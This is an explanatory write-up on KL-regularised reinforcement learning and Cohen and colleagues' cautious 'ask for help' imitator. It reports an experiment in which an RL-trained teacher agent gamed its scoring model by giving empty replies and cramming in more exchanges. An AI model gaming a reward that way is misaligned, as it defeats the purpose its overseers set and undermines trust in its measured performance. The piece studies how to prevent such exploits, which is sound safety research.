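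With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Each exchange took very few tokens, so the teacher could fit many into one conversation. It switched from double to single spacing to make room for more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used nearly all of that budget trying and partly succeeded.

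Most of the KL penalty came from the first few empty replies, because the base model rarely begins a lesson with silence. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost nothing to the penalty. The policy in the theorem also incurs a one-time penalty when it switches to a simple pattern.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero.

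| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. But the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A low divergence per token is therefore a poor sign of safety in long conversations.

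Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess about the data, but if it is right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, even though it was within 10 nats of the model.

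The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the agent could steer the model into it while incurring little KL penalty. But the theorem relies on reward maximisation itself having a short description, and silence's simplicity doesn't come from maximising reward. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Language models' tendency to continue whatever pattern is already in the text explains much of the result. The evidence is also limited to one task and six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

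### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. They use a design that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published in 2022. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it.

The imitator ranks its models by current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it kept assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person what to do with the remaining probability.

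Here is an example with three models of a driver and α = 0.05.

| Model | Weight | Continue | Brake | Swerve | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| B | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 0.815 | 0.101 | 0.084 | – |
| Imitator that asks for help | | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model C's weight of 0.01 is less than 0.05 times the total, so the cautious imitator drops it. The ordinary Bayesian imitator swerves 8.4% of the time. The cautious imitator asks for help 20% of the time. It never swerves, because model A gives swerving zero probability.

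The guarantee requires the true model of the demonstrator to be in the original collection. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops it. As long as that holds, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Replacing the demonstrator's probabilities with lower ones can only raise a policy's divergence, so

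KL(π‖π_D) ≤ KL(π‖imitator)

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never do something, a policy with a finite divergence from the person never does it either. A quantilizer's cap of 1/q on density ratios would also carry over to the person.

In an unprecedented situation, the remaining models are likely to disagree about almost everything. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages their predictions, which the reward maximiser can exploit. This imitator instead gives most actions very little probability and asks for help. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

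The optimiser must also be able to stop and ask, because every available action may exceed its budget. Having to ask could make it a poor assistant at first. If the shortest accurate program for the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long, α has to be smaller than 2^−1000, and the imitator will keep a vast number of models that disagree.

The requests do become rarer. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all steps, the total is finite. The probability must therefore approach zero, but the number of requests can keep growing. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition. The imitator would then make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps, and by the end of them it would be asking about once every thousand steps.

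Nobody knows how to build a practical version. The exact imitator is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. If all the networks learned from the same data and all assign an exploit a probability of one in a million, the lowest probability is still one in a million.

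They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what a system can achieve. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible.

### From ideal imitators to trained networks

Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, which no real system can do. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If an optimiser can exploit even that model, they argue, we should be wary of machine-learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. That view is plausible but unproven, and unless it is true, the theorem's numbers do not apply to neural networks.

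Trained networks also give some probability to behaviour that people would never show, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Its size matters more than the fact that it isn't zero. Suppose an exploit is 200 tokens long, and each token has a probability of one in a thousand given those before it. Producing it reliably would take about 1,380 nats, far beyond any normal KL budget. An exploit that soon settles into a pattern the model expects to continue, as silence did, might take fewer than 20.

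Simple exploits are the most serious concern for both ideal imitators and networks, because repetition, flattery or refusing to answer may require only a few nats of KL divergence from the base model. A long, intricate attack requires far more unless the base model has seen something similar, so the KL penalty guards against it well. Unlike a Bayesian imitator, a network may also be far too confident in new situations, which could make a dangerous action much less or much more likely than the theorem suggests.

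The peer-reviewed version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularised to a purely predictive base. This is too broad, since DAPO and many later recipes have no KL penalty. Those recipes avoid the problem of an unreliable base only by dropping the limit on how far the model can move from it.

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of the theorem or the remedy. A useful test would place an imitator of a known demonstrator in situations missing from its training data, and measure how many nats of KL divergence from the imitator a policy needs to do something the demonstrator never would. Researchers could use a scripted demonstrator, whose probabilities they would know exactly.

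A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested checking outputs at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text. A lesson in which nobody speaks may look normal from one token to the next, but its summary would be strange. The commenter had not tested the idea. But a summary contains no more information than the text it came from, so the KL divergence between two distributions of summaries is never larger than the divergence between the full texts. If the imitator assigns too much probability to silent lessons, it will also assign too much to summaries of them. The check could help only if a separate model of summaries predicted more accurately how people teach.
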